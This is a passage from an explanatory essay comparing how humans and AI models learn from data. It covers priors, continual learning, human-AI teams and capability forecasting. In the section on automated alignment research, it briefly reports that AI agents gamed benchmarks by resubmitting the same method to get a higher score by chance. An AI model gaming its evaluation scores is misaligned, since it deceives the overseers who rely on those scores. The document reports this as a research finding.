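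Kim and colleagues held this off with much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here λ sets how strongly the parameters are shrunk. A parameter stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it up, which makes it harder for the network to store the quirks of a single passage. The best value of λ was about 30 times the usual value. Kim and colleagues also trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions (an ensemble), so that mistakes that only one network made partly canceled out.

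To compare recipes without fixing a compute budget, they estimated the loss that each one would approach as the networks became larger and more numerous. Their baseline would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best recipe trained on 200 million tokens. That figure comes from extending fitted curves to infinite compute, so nobody will get quite that much, but a good part of the gain is available in practice. They kept 83% of the benefit of ensembling when they distilled an ensemble into a single network an eighth of its size. In a separate test on mathematical text, their methods were 17.5 times as data-efficient as ordinary continued training.

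Another approach is to train a diffusion language model, which learns to restore text in which random words are missing, so each pass over a sentence is a slightly different problem. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found in 2025 that such models could train on the same text about 100 times and keep learning almost as if it were new. With enough compute, they did better than ordinary models trained on the same text.

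In early 2026 the research company Q Labs started an open contest called NanoGPT Slowrun, in which contestants train language models on 100 million tokens of text with as much compute as they like. Within weeks, an ensemble of large networks had matched a standard model trained on about ten times as much text.

A program can learn from as little as a single puzzle. CompressARC, which won third place in a 2025 ARC Prize contest for papers, trains a new network on each colored-grid puzzle and looks for the shortest description that reproduces the examples. ARC Prize reports that it solves about 20 to 34% of the puzzles in the first benchmark with no other training data, but only about 4% in the harder second one. Faisal reports that a small network of 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the second benchmark in 2026. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, so large models' earlier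 training still makes a big difference.

None of this comes close to closing the overall gap in language data. A tenfold saving at commercial scale would cut the words a model like Llama 3.1 needs from about 12 trillion to 1.2 trillion, which is still about 14,000 times the 84 million a twelve-year-old has heard. The saving might not hold at that scale, because Kim and colleagues' experiments used less than 2 billion tokens. Some of the remaining gap is due to the model learning more than the child rather than learning less efficiently, since its training text has to supply facts the child doesn't know about subjects such as tax law, organic chemistry and medieval history.

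## Why people learn from less

People are more sample-efficient than models partly because they start out knowing more. The Atari tester, for example, had years of experience that the network lacked. People may also get more useful experience than models do, or learn more from the same experience. All three explanations could be true, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### What people already know

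A prior is what a learner brings to a task before seeing any of its data. An idealized case shows how much a prior can save. Suppose a learner is looking for the right rule, and each observation halves the total probability of the wrong ones. If the learner gives the right rule a probability p at the start, singling it out takes about

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

observations. A learner that considers a million rules equally likely needs about 20. A learner that already gives the right rule a probability of one in eight needs only 3, although it learns in exactly the same way.

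Some of the most useful human priors appear in infancy. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) describes two of them. Intuitive physics includes the ability to track objects and dismiss physically implausible movements. Intuitive psychology is the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. These priors almost always hold in new tasks, so people don't have to relearn them each time. The paper also describes how people build on what they know, by combining familiar parts into new ideas and using earlier tasks to learn later ones faster.

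In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge helps by preventing players from using it. They built a simple game where the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and monsters. Then they redrew the game to hide what things were, without changing the layout or the shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version, with no instructions about the goal.

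| Version of the game | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| A different look for every platform and ladder | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
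| Plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| No visual clues of any of these kinds | 20 minutes | 40 |

Very general knowledge mattered most. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell which things were worth investigating, or couldn't assume that similar things behave alike, than when they couldn't recognize a key. The figure of 20 minutes is probably too low, because many people gave up on that version. Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to encourage players to continue.

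They also compared people with a learning program on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 actions with the normal pictures and 6,500 with disguised ones. The program, which had a built-in reward for curiosity, needed about 4 million with either. Disguising the pictures therefore cut the human advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. At the same rate of play, the 20 minutes people spent on the hardest version of the larger game comes to about 65,000 actions. That is still about 60 times fewer than the program needed for the smaller, easier game.

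Visual knowledge therefore explains a lot of the human advantage in these games, but not all of it. Some of the rest must come from knowledge that the redrawn games left intact, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. (Programs have also become far more efficient since 2018, so a newer one would probably reduce the remaining gap.)

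Strong priors can also make people perform worse. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed that reaching her was the goal, and walked straight to her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward, because it found prizes by chance that were hidden in the empty space.

### Evolution as pretraining

People acquire some of this knowledge during their lives, but evolution may have supplied the rest. On this view, evolution played the role of pretraining, the long main training run of a language model, and childhood only refines the result. If so, comparing a child's few million words a year with a model's trillions is unfair, because the model must also learn what the child inherited from hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

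In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) makes a strong case that animals inherit a great deal. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' kind of burrow. Zador describes evolution and learning as two nested loops. Evolution is the outer loop, which adjusts what animals are born with over generations, and learning is the inner loop, which runs over a single life.

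But the human genome is far too small to hold a finished brain, as Kurzweil also argued. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can be one of four letters and so holds 2 bits. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections between them, and naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits:

$$\text{genome: } 3 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits}$$

$$\text{wiring: } 10^{14} \times \log_2 10^{11} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

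A full list of connections would therefore need about 600,000 times more space than the genome has. Zador concludes that the genome must instead contain rules for wiring a brain, such as "repeat this small circuit".

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an AI interview podcast, makes a similar argument against the pretraining analogy in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), but compares the genome with AI models instead of with the brain's wiring. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, which is more than Zador's figure but far too small to hold the terabytes of parameters in the largest models. He thinks that evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, and that each brain still does the equivalent of training for itself. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page from Wellesley College, points out that people's genes don't vary with the language they speak, so anything they inherit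 for language has to work for every language.

The calculation rules out an inherited list of connections, but a short set of rules might still produce a skilled brain. Zador and three colleagues tested this on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). They trained a network of about 600,000 parameters to recognize handwritten digits, while training a tiny "genome" network to generate those parameters from a short label for each neuron. With a genome 322 times smaller than the network, the generated network got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one. With a genome about 1,000 times smaller, it still got 79%.

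So a small genome can pass on skill, at least for an easy task and with far less compression than a human brain would need. But the inherited skill gave the networks only a head start. On a harder set of photographs, networks that inherited skill began at a higher accuracy and then improved along the same curve as networks that started from nothing. A network with inherited skill at digits was even slightly slower to learn to recognize clothes. Human sample efficiency requires learning new things quickly, and these experiments are weak evidence that evolution could provide that ability just by passing on compressed skills. Inherited ways of learning, such as curiosity, could matter more and take up little space. In Dubey and colleagues' small game, a standard program without a reward for curiosity did not come close to finishing in 10 million steps.

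### Choosing what to learn from

People can also choose their own experience, which can greatly reduce how much they need. Suppose a plant dies if its water is saltier than some limit, and the limit could be at any of a million levels. An experimenter who tests the middle of the remaining range each time needs about 20 plants to find the limit. Someone who only observes plants at random levels needs around a million to find it as precisely. The advantage is usually much smaller because a test of a real question rarely rules out half the possibilities, but a language model can't choose its data at all during pretraining.

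Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, considers this the central difference. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argues that infants learn by trying things and seeing what happens, since nobody shows them how to move their eyes or hands. Language models learn what a person would say in a given situation, which Sutton thinks is no substitute for learning what will happen. Patel replies that people also learn a lot by imitation. He says nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton accepts the example but calls such learning a small layer on top of trial and error.

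How much people need to learn from others depends on the skill. A child can learn to grasp a cup without a teacher, but almost nobody could rediscover organic chemistry alone. Language models get enormous amounts of the written knowledge that people learn from others, but much less practice at acting and seeing the results. Training by reward gives them some of this practice, but mostly on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

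Teaching may help because a good teacher notices what a pupil has misunderstood and corrects it, which a fixed collection of text can't do. The easy-to-hard order of a school curriculum may matter less, since contestants in the BabyLM Challenge gained little by ordering their text this way, according to Samuel Knoche's essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026).

The amount people see and hear seems less important. Patel and Steven Byrnes point out that people who are blind from birth are generally as intelligent as everyone else, even though vision accounts for nearly all the raw data that reaches the brain. This is good evidence against the idea that children need so few words because their eyes supply the equivalent of trillions more. The senses may still matter, because touch and movement could teach a child most of the same things about objects with far less data.

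### Learning more from the same experience

Nobody knows exactly how the brain adjusts its connections. Neural networks calculate how each parameter affected the error and adjust them all together, which would be hard for living cells to do. Knoche notes that the alternatives researchers have proposed for the brain don't work better than the standard method on the problems and chips that AI companies use. But this is evidence only about the rules people have proposed, and the brain may use a different one.

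A brain might also get more out of its experience by being bigger. Knoche puts it at about 150 trillion connections, some 15 times the rumored number of parameters in the largest models, and larger networks need less data to reach the same loss. The Chinchilla scaling law shows how far this could go:

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D the amount of data. If a developer has divided compute between them in the best way, the term for parameters is β/α times as large as the term for data. Making the network infinitely large removes the first term, so the second can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the loss. The amount of data can then shrink by a factor of

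$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx 8.5$$

with the published values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Patel, who rounds this to 10, concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve, since the gap in words is in the tens of thousands or more. This seems right for networks trained in the usual way. But the formula describes one method of training, and a different method might make much better use of a huge network. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, proposes combining huge networks with very large adjustments at each step and small, varied collections of data. This is still a hypothesis.

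Imagined practice is a more established way to save real experience. Dreamer 4, a program from 2025, learned from 2,500 hours of recordings to predict what happens in the video game Minecraft, then practiced inside its own predictions. It learned to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in the right order, without playing the real game. Knoche thinks the brain does something similar and that this explains part of the gap between people and programs. Byrnes objects that imagined practice still counts as practice. People have limited time for it, because someone replaying a chess game in their head mostly stops paying attention to anything else, whereas a program can imagine millions of games. If Byrnes is right, programs that need only two hours of real play still learn far less efficiently than people.

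Models also get very little information from each attempt when they train by reward. Learning whether an attempt succeeded provides one bit if the model succeeds half the time, but an average of 0.08 bits if it succeeds 1% of the time, even though the attempt may have taken tens of thousands of tokens. Patel makes this point in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) and contrasts models with animals, which learn from everything they observe along the way. Getting so little information per attempt is probably one reason developers have a model attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times.

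### Comparing a trained model with an adult

A trained language model facing a new task is more like an adult than a newborn, so a fair comparison counts only the new experience it needs. That amount depends on how the model learns. Patel estimates that developers need hundreds of experts to write examples and grade answers when they add a skill by changing the model's parameters. Patel says an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. But the same model can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading the instructions once, because in-context learning doesn't change its parameters. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, models scored under 1% in March 2026, but the best models now need fewer actions than the human baseline if they can keep their earlier reasoning between moves.

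Researchers can deliberately train a network to have this ability. In 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack the basic human skill of understanding new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who learns a new verb can immediately use it with "twice" or "backwards". *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) tested people and a small network on this skill using made-up languages. In one, "dax" meant a red circle and "dax fep" meant three red circles, and the learner had to work out from 14 examples what new phrases meant. People got about 81% right, while the network got about 82% and made similar kinds of mistakes.

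Lake and Baroni had first trained the network on about 100,000 other made-up languages, each with its own rules, so the network could do well only by working out the rules from the examples. This gave it a prior suited to such puzzles. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes the general principle that training on many related tasks gives a network a prior over tasks, which lets it solve new ones quickly. The result counters Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim about what networks can do, but it doesn't show that networks learn to do it as efficiently as people, who had never practiced on thousands of artificial languages. The network also did badly at kinds of generalization that its training hadn't covered.

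*How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes another experiment, in which networks that had already learned to recognize images had to learn new objects from fewer than ten examples. People learned faster than even the best network, so the earlier training didn't remove the whole human advantage.

Driving is harder to judge. A teenager learns in tens of hours, while self-driving systems have needed many lifetimes of driving. Knoche argues that the teenager has had nearly two decades of preparation, and that a car's computer is too small for a fair comparison. Tesla's has room for about 32 billion parameters, thousands of times fewer than the brain has connections. Byrnes accepts that the comparison is unfair, but replies that nobody can yet build a program that could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching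 videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Knoche agrees that some ideas are still missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of existing game-playing programs could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Until somebody tries it, driving is evidence that people can do something current systems can't, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the brain's way of learning.

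### Learning that lasts

An adult who learns something at work usually still knows it the next day, but a model normally loses what it learned in context when the session ends, unless somebody saves it as text. People and models therefore differ more clearly in continual learning, which means retaining what is learned during use without losing old skills, than in learning speed.

*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) illustrates this with saxophone lessons in which a student gets one try, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher then writes instructions for the next student, who has never held the instrument. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. Patel had spent over 100 hours trying to use language models to help produce Patel's podcast. After several corrections, a model editing an essay with Patel would begin to make good suggestions,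 but it would lose that sense of Patel's taste when the session ended. Written summaries helped only partly. For example, a coding model would undo an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model as people use it, but this leads to catastrophic forgetting. Each training step changes the parameters to reduce the error on the new examples, and nothing in the calculation protects older skills that rely on the same parameters. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, explains how the brain seems to avoid this. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly.

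According to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, researchers have three main ways to reduce forgetting. They can mix old examples into the new training, add fresh capacity for new skills, or make important parameters harder to change. DeepMind's version of the last method, from 2017, adds a penalty to the error:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

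Here F_i measures how much the old skills depend on parameter i, and λ sets the strength of the protection. If λ is too small the network forgets, and if it is too large the network can't learn anything new.

Sutton expects the solution to come from a different design, with no separate training phase. He argues that the world is too big for anyone to teach a model everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to learn what particular clients want, which no general training could have covered. Patel agrees about the problem but sees no need to start again, because pretraining could provide the prior from which a model learns by experience. The record supports Patel, since the models that learned advanced mathematics through reward started from pretraining on human text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* that continual learning can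 be a property of a whole system. A model with fixed parameters could improve at a job if the software around it stored good enough notes.

AI companies have mostly bet on in-context learning, as Patel describes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). If a model could keep six months of work in its input, it might not need to change its parameters. Patel estimates that people hear or read 2,000 words an hour at work. Over six months of eight-hour working days, that comes to about 2 million words, or 2.7 million tokens. The text alone might fit, since some models already accept a million tokens or more. But models tend to become less reliable with very long inputs, and much of what people learn at work is hard to put into words. Patel also argues that people compress their experience as they store it, and that this helps them apply it to new situations.

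Researchers disagree about how hard the remaining problem is. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, while Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in December 2025 that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Progress since then has been real but partial:

- Google's experimental design Hope, from late 2025, has some parts that change quickly and others that change slowly. It did better than a standard Transformer on language tests, but Gabe Goodhart of IBM says it doesn't solve forgetting.
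- A method from MIT uses one model as both teacher and student. Geeky Gadgets' *Why AI Models Forget & How MIT Fixed It With Knowledge Retention* reports that it reduces forgetting but needs more compute than ordinary training.
- NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a system for robots that adjusts its predictions while planning, for example when an object is lighter than expected.

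Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes him as calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Even if he is right, companies may hesitate to release models that keep learning. Goodhart points out that customers trust a model partly because it works the same way from day to day, and a model that kept learning could behave differently for each customer.

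## Where machine and human learning complement each other

Two learners are complementary only if their errors or costs differ enough that dividing or combining the work is better than leaving it to either one alone. A language model can train on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, and a person can remember next month what a client wanted today, but these differences don't by themselves make them complementary. An accountant and a calculator also do sums very differently, yet letting the accountant overrule the calculator doesn't make the totals more accurate.

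### Knowing whom to trust

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two results that people often confuse. Augmentation means a person with a model does better than the person alone. Synergy means the pair does better than either alone, and only synergy shows that the two are complementary.

They illustrate the difference with an experiment in which people saw a model's answer before giving their own. Suppose the person is right with probability h and the model with probability m, and their errors are unrelated. If the pair settles a share q of their disputes correctly (the cases where exactly one of them is right), then

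$$\text{accuracy of the pair} = hm + q\,\big[h(1-m) + m(1-h)\big]$$

The last two columns of the table come from this formula, and the rest are the experiment's results.

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Pair | Disputes settled correctly | Share needed to match the better partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | 86% | 61% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 60% | 69% |

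On hotel reviews, the person and the model together would have done better if the person had always accepted the model's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who outperform the model at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. A person and a model that make different errors could therefore correct each other, but they can easily fail to.

### Copies that pool what they learn

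The best-known explanation of why machines and people should be good at different things comes from Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*. Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, starts from the hardware. A digital model is a list of numbers that works the same way on any suitable chip. A developer can therefore run thousands of identical copies, train each on different data, and average the changes. With K copies, one round of training becomes

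$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \,\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla L_k(\theta)$$

where ∇L_k(θ) is the list of slopes that copy k calculated from its own data. If every copy used the same amount of data, the average is exactly what one copy would have calculated from all of it, so each copy learns from what the others saw. This works only while the copies stay nearly identical. In two networks that trained separately, the same parameter usually does different jobs, and averaging them tends to ruin both.

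A brain can't share knowledge this way, because its knowledge depends on the quirks of its own cells, and another brain has no matching connections to copy the values into. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal, since the knowledge dies with the hardware. People can pass on what they know only by having others imitate them, which he calls "a slow and painful process".

CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton's estimate that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their weight changes. Linguists have estimated that speech carries about 39 bits a second, so a trillion bits would take about 800 years to say aloud. The comparison exaggerates the machines' advantage, because many of those bits must be noise or repetition, and one good sentence from a teacher can clear up a misunderstanding.

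People have far more connections for the amount they experience. The brain has about 100 trillion, which is a hundred times as many as a model with a trillion parameters, though perhaps only ten or fifteen times as many as the largest models now have. A twelve-year-old has heard at most one word for every million or so connections, while Llama 3.1 trained on nearly 40 tokens for every parameter. A model has to squeeze a huge amount of experience into relatively little space. A brain has space to spare, so it would make sense for it to get as much as possible out of each experience. (Under the usual scaling laws, though, extra size alone can't explain how little data people need.)

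### What each should be good at

Pooling helps most where there is a lot of data to pool. Machines should also do well where a computer can check the results, because checking can make up for poor judgment. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A model whose ideas work 2% of the time has a 95% chance of producing at least one good idea in 150 attempts. A researcher whose ideas work 30% of the time, but who can try only one, has a 30% chance. Without a way to check its ideas, the model can't tell which to keep, and if it picks one at random, its chance falls to 2%. People should therefore do better where each result takes months to arrive, or where the only way to tell a good result from a bad one is by judgment.

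Scarce feedback probably favors people only where nobody can create similar tasks for a model to practice on with automatic scoring. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 give players very little feedback, yet GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people in ARC Prize's tests. Feedback is scarce only within each game, and a model may already have practiced on similar games that are scored automatically.

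### Research with a score to improve

Two studies from August 2026 come close to testing the prediction. Both compared models with experienced AI safety researchers, but only one gave the models a score to improve.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the small model with it for about half an hour, get a score based on three to five benchmarks, and post the result for the other agents to build on. This is a slower version of Hinton's pooling, through text instead of parameters, and it seems to have helped. In a single test on sycophancy,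 agents that could read each other's results closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 17% for agents that couldn't.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each and not counting the graphics chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

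The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so probably owed something to luck. The contest is good evidence that repeated testing beats a single expert guess, but it doesn't show that the agents had better ideas. A smaller study did let people iterate. The blog Intelligibberish (2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on a method for letting a weaker model supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the performance gap they were working on. Nine agents closed 97% of it in five days, for $18,000. Two people are a tiny sample, but the result suggests that the researchers in the first contest would still have lost if they had been able to iterate.

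Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas and machine search work better together. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. This is evidence against humans and machines complementing each other in coming up with ideas, at least for problems like these, though all the agents had already read what people had published on the subject.

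### Research without one

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment without any score to improve. A model read two proposals for AI safety research and had to pick the one an experienced researcher had rated higher. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time, and nearly all the others did about as well as a coin toss. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree 77% of the time.

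This fits the prediction, but the human advantage may be smaller than it looks. The answers counted as correct are people's preferences, which gives people an advantage. Nobody knows which proposals would have worked. Baig and colleagues also kept only pairs where the researcher felt strongly confident after discussing the proposals with a colleague and had given them scores out of five that differed by at least two points. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either side had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

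Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that once a shortcut is removed, scores have fallen with newer models, especially OpenAI's, and have dropped below chance. He suggests that the models may have a different research philosophy. That is reasonable, because a model that knew nothing would score about 50%, and one that scores well below that is consistently picking what the researchers rejected. With only 92 pairs, however, a score in the low 40s could still be bad luck.

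A model with different tastes could be a useful partner if the ideas that only it proposes were good, but *IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests they aren't. Six models read the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers people published in 2026. In blind expert reviews, the proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. The comparison may be partly unfair, because the reviewers could only estimate success and the published papers had already gone through a lot of selection. Still, the results give no sign that models are finding good directions people have overlooked.

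Models can have good research judgment when results come back within hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the ability to design experiments on eight machine learning problems with quick, automatic scoring. Models and 24 human experts proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same scores as the best expert attempts with 2.3 times less computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. Models still seem to lack judgment about questions where results come back late or never, though people may not be very good at those either.

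### Physical skills

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He attributed this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been evolving better perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that people still find it difficult.

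Hinton's comparison suggests that data is another explanation. Perception was half of Moravec's example, and machines became good at recognizing images and speech once they could train on enormous collections of photographs and recordings. No comparable collection exists for handling objects. The web has many sandwich recipes but almost no data on how hard to grip the bread. A robot also has to practice in real time, and simulators often get friction and soft materials wrong.

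If a lack of data is the main obstacle for robots, people's advantage in physical work could shrink quickly. An 18-year-old has been awake for about 100,000 hours, and 10,000 robots that pooled their learning would collect that much experience in about 10 hours. According to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, Hinton expects neural networks to learn much faster if they can manipulate the physical world. But robots doing the same job would mostly repeat each other's experience, and people would have to build and maintain them. Evolution's contribution may also be harder to replace than Hinton's comparison implies, since self-driving systems still need far more practice than a teenager does.

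### Do pairs beat the better partner?

The hotel-review result is typical. Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much individual scores vary). People working with AI did much better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two partners working alone.

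*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. This time, AI agents found and read the papers.

| Measure | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% interval for the second comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

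If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. This is a large benefit, but it is augmentation, not synergy. Most research lacks the data to distinguish the two. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis included a measurement of the AI working alone.

Comparing the pairs with the better partner is slightly unfair to the pairs, because the higher of two noisy results tends to be an overestimate and people often don't know beforehand which partner will be better. Still, the 2024 analysis found that the pairs beat both partners when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

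The way people and AI worked together may explain much of the loss. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI advised a person who made the final decision, so both did the whole task and the person could overrule a better answer. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. In the newer analysis, pairs that divided the work did better by both measures. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that dividing the work helps, because those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways.

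The type of task seems to matter too. In the 2024 analysis, pairs did worse than the better partner alone when they had to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27), and slightly better when they created something, such as text or an image (g = 0.19, which could be chance). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. The work on the new 3SUM algorithm was also divided, but there the AI supplied the idea and people simplified it.

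Chess players were among the first to try combining human and machine abilities. Garry Kasparov promoted matches between human–computer teams from 1998. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov later attributed their win to a better way of working with the machines. For a few years, the best teams were probably stronger than any program alone. Programs have since become so strong that nearly all top-level games of correspondence chess, where players may consult them, end in draws. This leaves very little for a person to improve, though the draws don't prove that people contribute nothing, since perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw.

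### Will it last?

The chess record suggests that people and machines stop complementing each other once machines get good enough. The formula for pairs explains why. If the bird model improved from 73% to 99% accuracy while people stayed at 81%, and the pair settled every dispute correctly, adding a person would raise accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. The pair would have to settle 96% of disputes correctly to match the model alone.

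Models are also improving quickly at things people used to do better. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, the best models' efficiency in using experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has risen much more steadily, doubling about every 15 months. People can also learn from machines. Plaat notes that Go players study AlphaGo's games for its unusual moves. This makes them better players, but it probably also makes them play more like the program, so they can catch fewer of its errors.

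Comparative advantage could keep people useful even if models became better at everything. Suppose a model can produce either ten experiment designs or two careful reviews in an hour, while a person can produce one of either. Each review takes the place of five designs if the model does it but only one if the person does, so the person should do the reviewing. This depends on model time being scarce, however, and as Hinton points out, digital models are easy to copy. If an agent costs $4 an hour and a researcher $150, anyone who wants more reviews will run another agent.

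A better reason to expect complementarity to last is that somebody has to decide what counts as success. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods that score well, and people refine the results. The benchmarks also need watching, because the agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Agents also have no score to improve when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it.

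Models could eventually learn to do this too. Baig and colleagues think future models could match people on their test, because Fable 5 already got 69% right when the two proposals addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, it put too much weight on how directly each one answered it. But training a model to predict what researchers prefer requires more of their judgments, and on hard questions those judgments are slow to collect and researchers often disagree.

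## What this means for forecasting AI capabilities

### How the early forecasts fared

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves's case against human-level AI by 2045 depended on the premise that nobody could write the software without first understanding human cognition. That date is still 19 years away, but the premise has already proved false, because training a neural network requires a way to score its output but not a theory of how to produce it.

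Ray Kurzweil agreed that faster chips alone wouldn't be enough, but his dates still came mainly from hardware curves. In 2001 he estimated that the price-performance of processors was doubling every year, which over 25 years would let a fixed budget buy 33 million times as much compute. At the more recent rate of 1.4 times a year, it would buy about 4,500 times as much. Yet his best-known prediction, human-level AI by 2029, looks much more plausible now than it did in 2011, because companies multiplied their spending on training and training software improved severalfold a year, which together made up for the slower improvement in chips. If the prediction turns out to be nearly right, it will be partly because its errors canceled out, which is a poor reason to trust the same method again.

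### Growth accounting

Economists use growth accounting to split a country's growth into the parts that come from more workers, more machines and better technology. The same approach works for effective compute, because the yearly growth factors multiply:

$$g_{\text{effective}} = g_{\text{chips}} \times g_{\text{spending}} \times g_{\text{software}}$$

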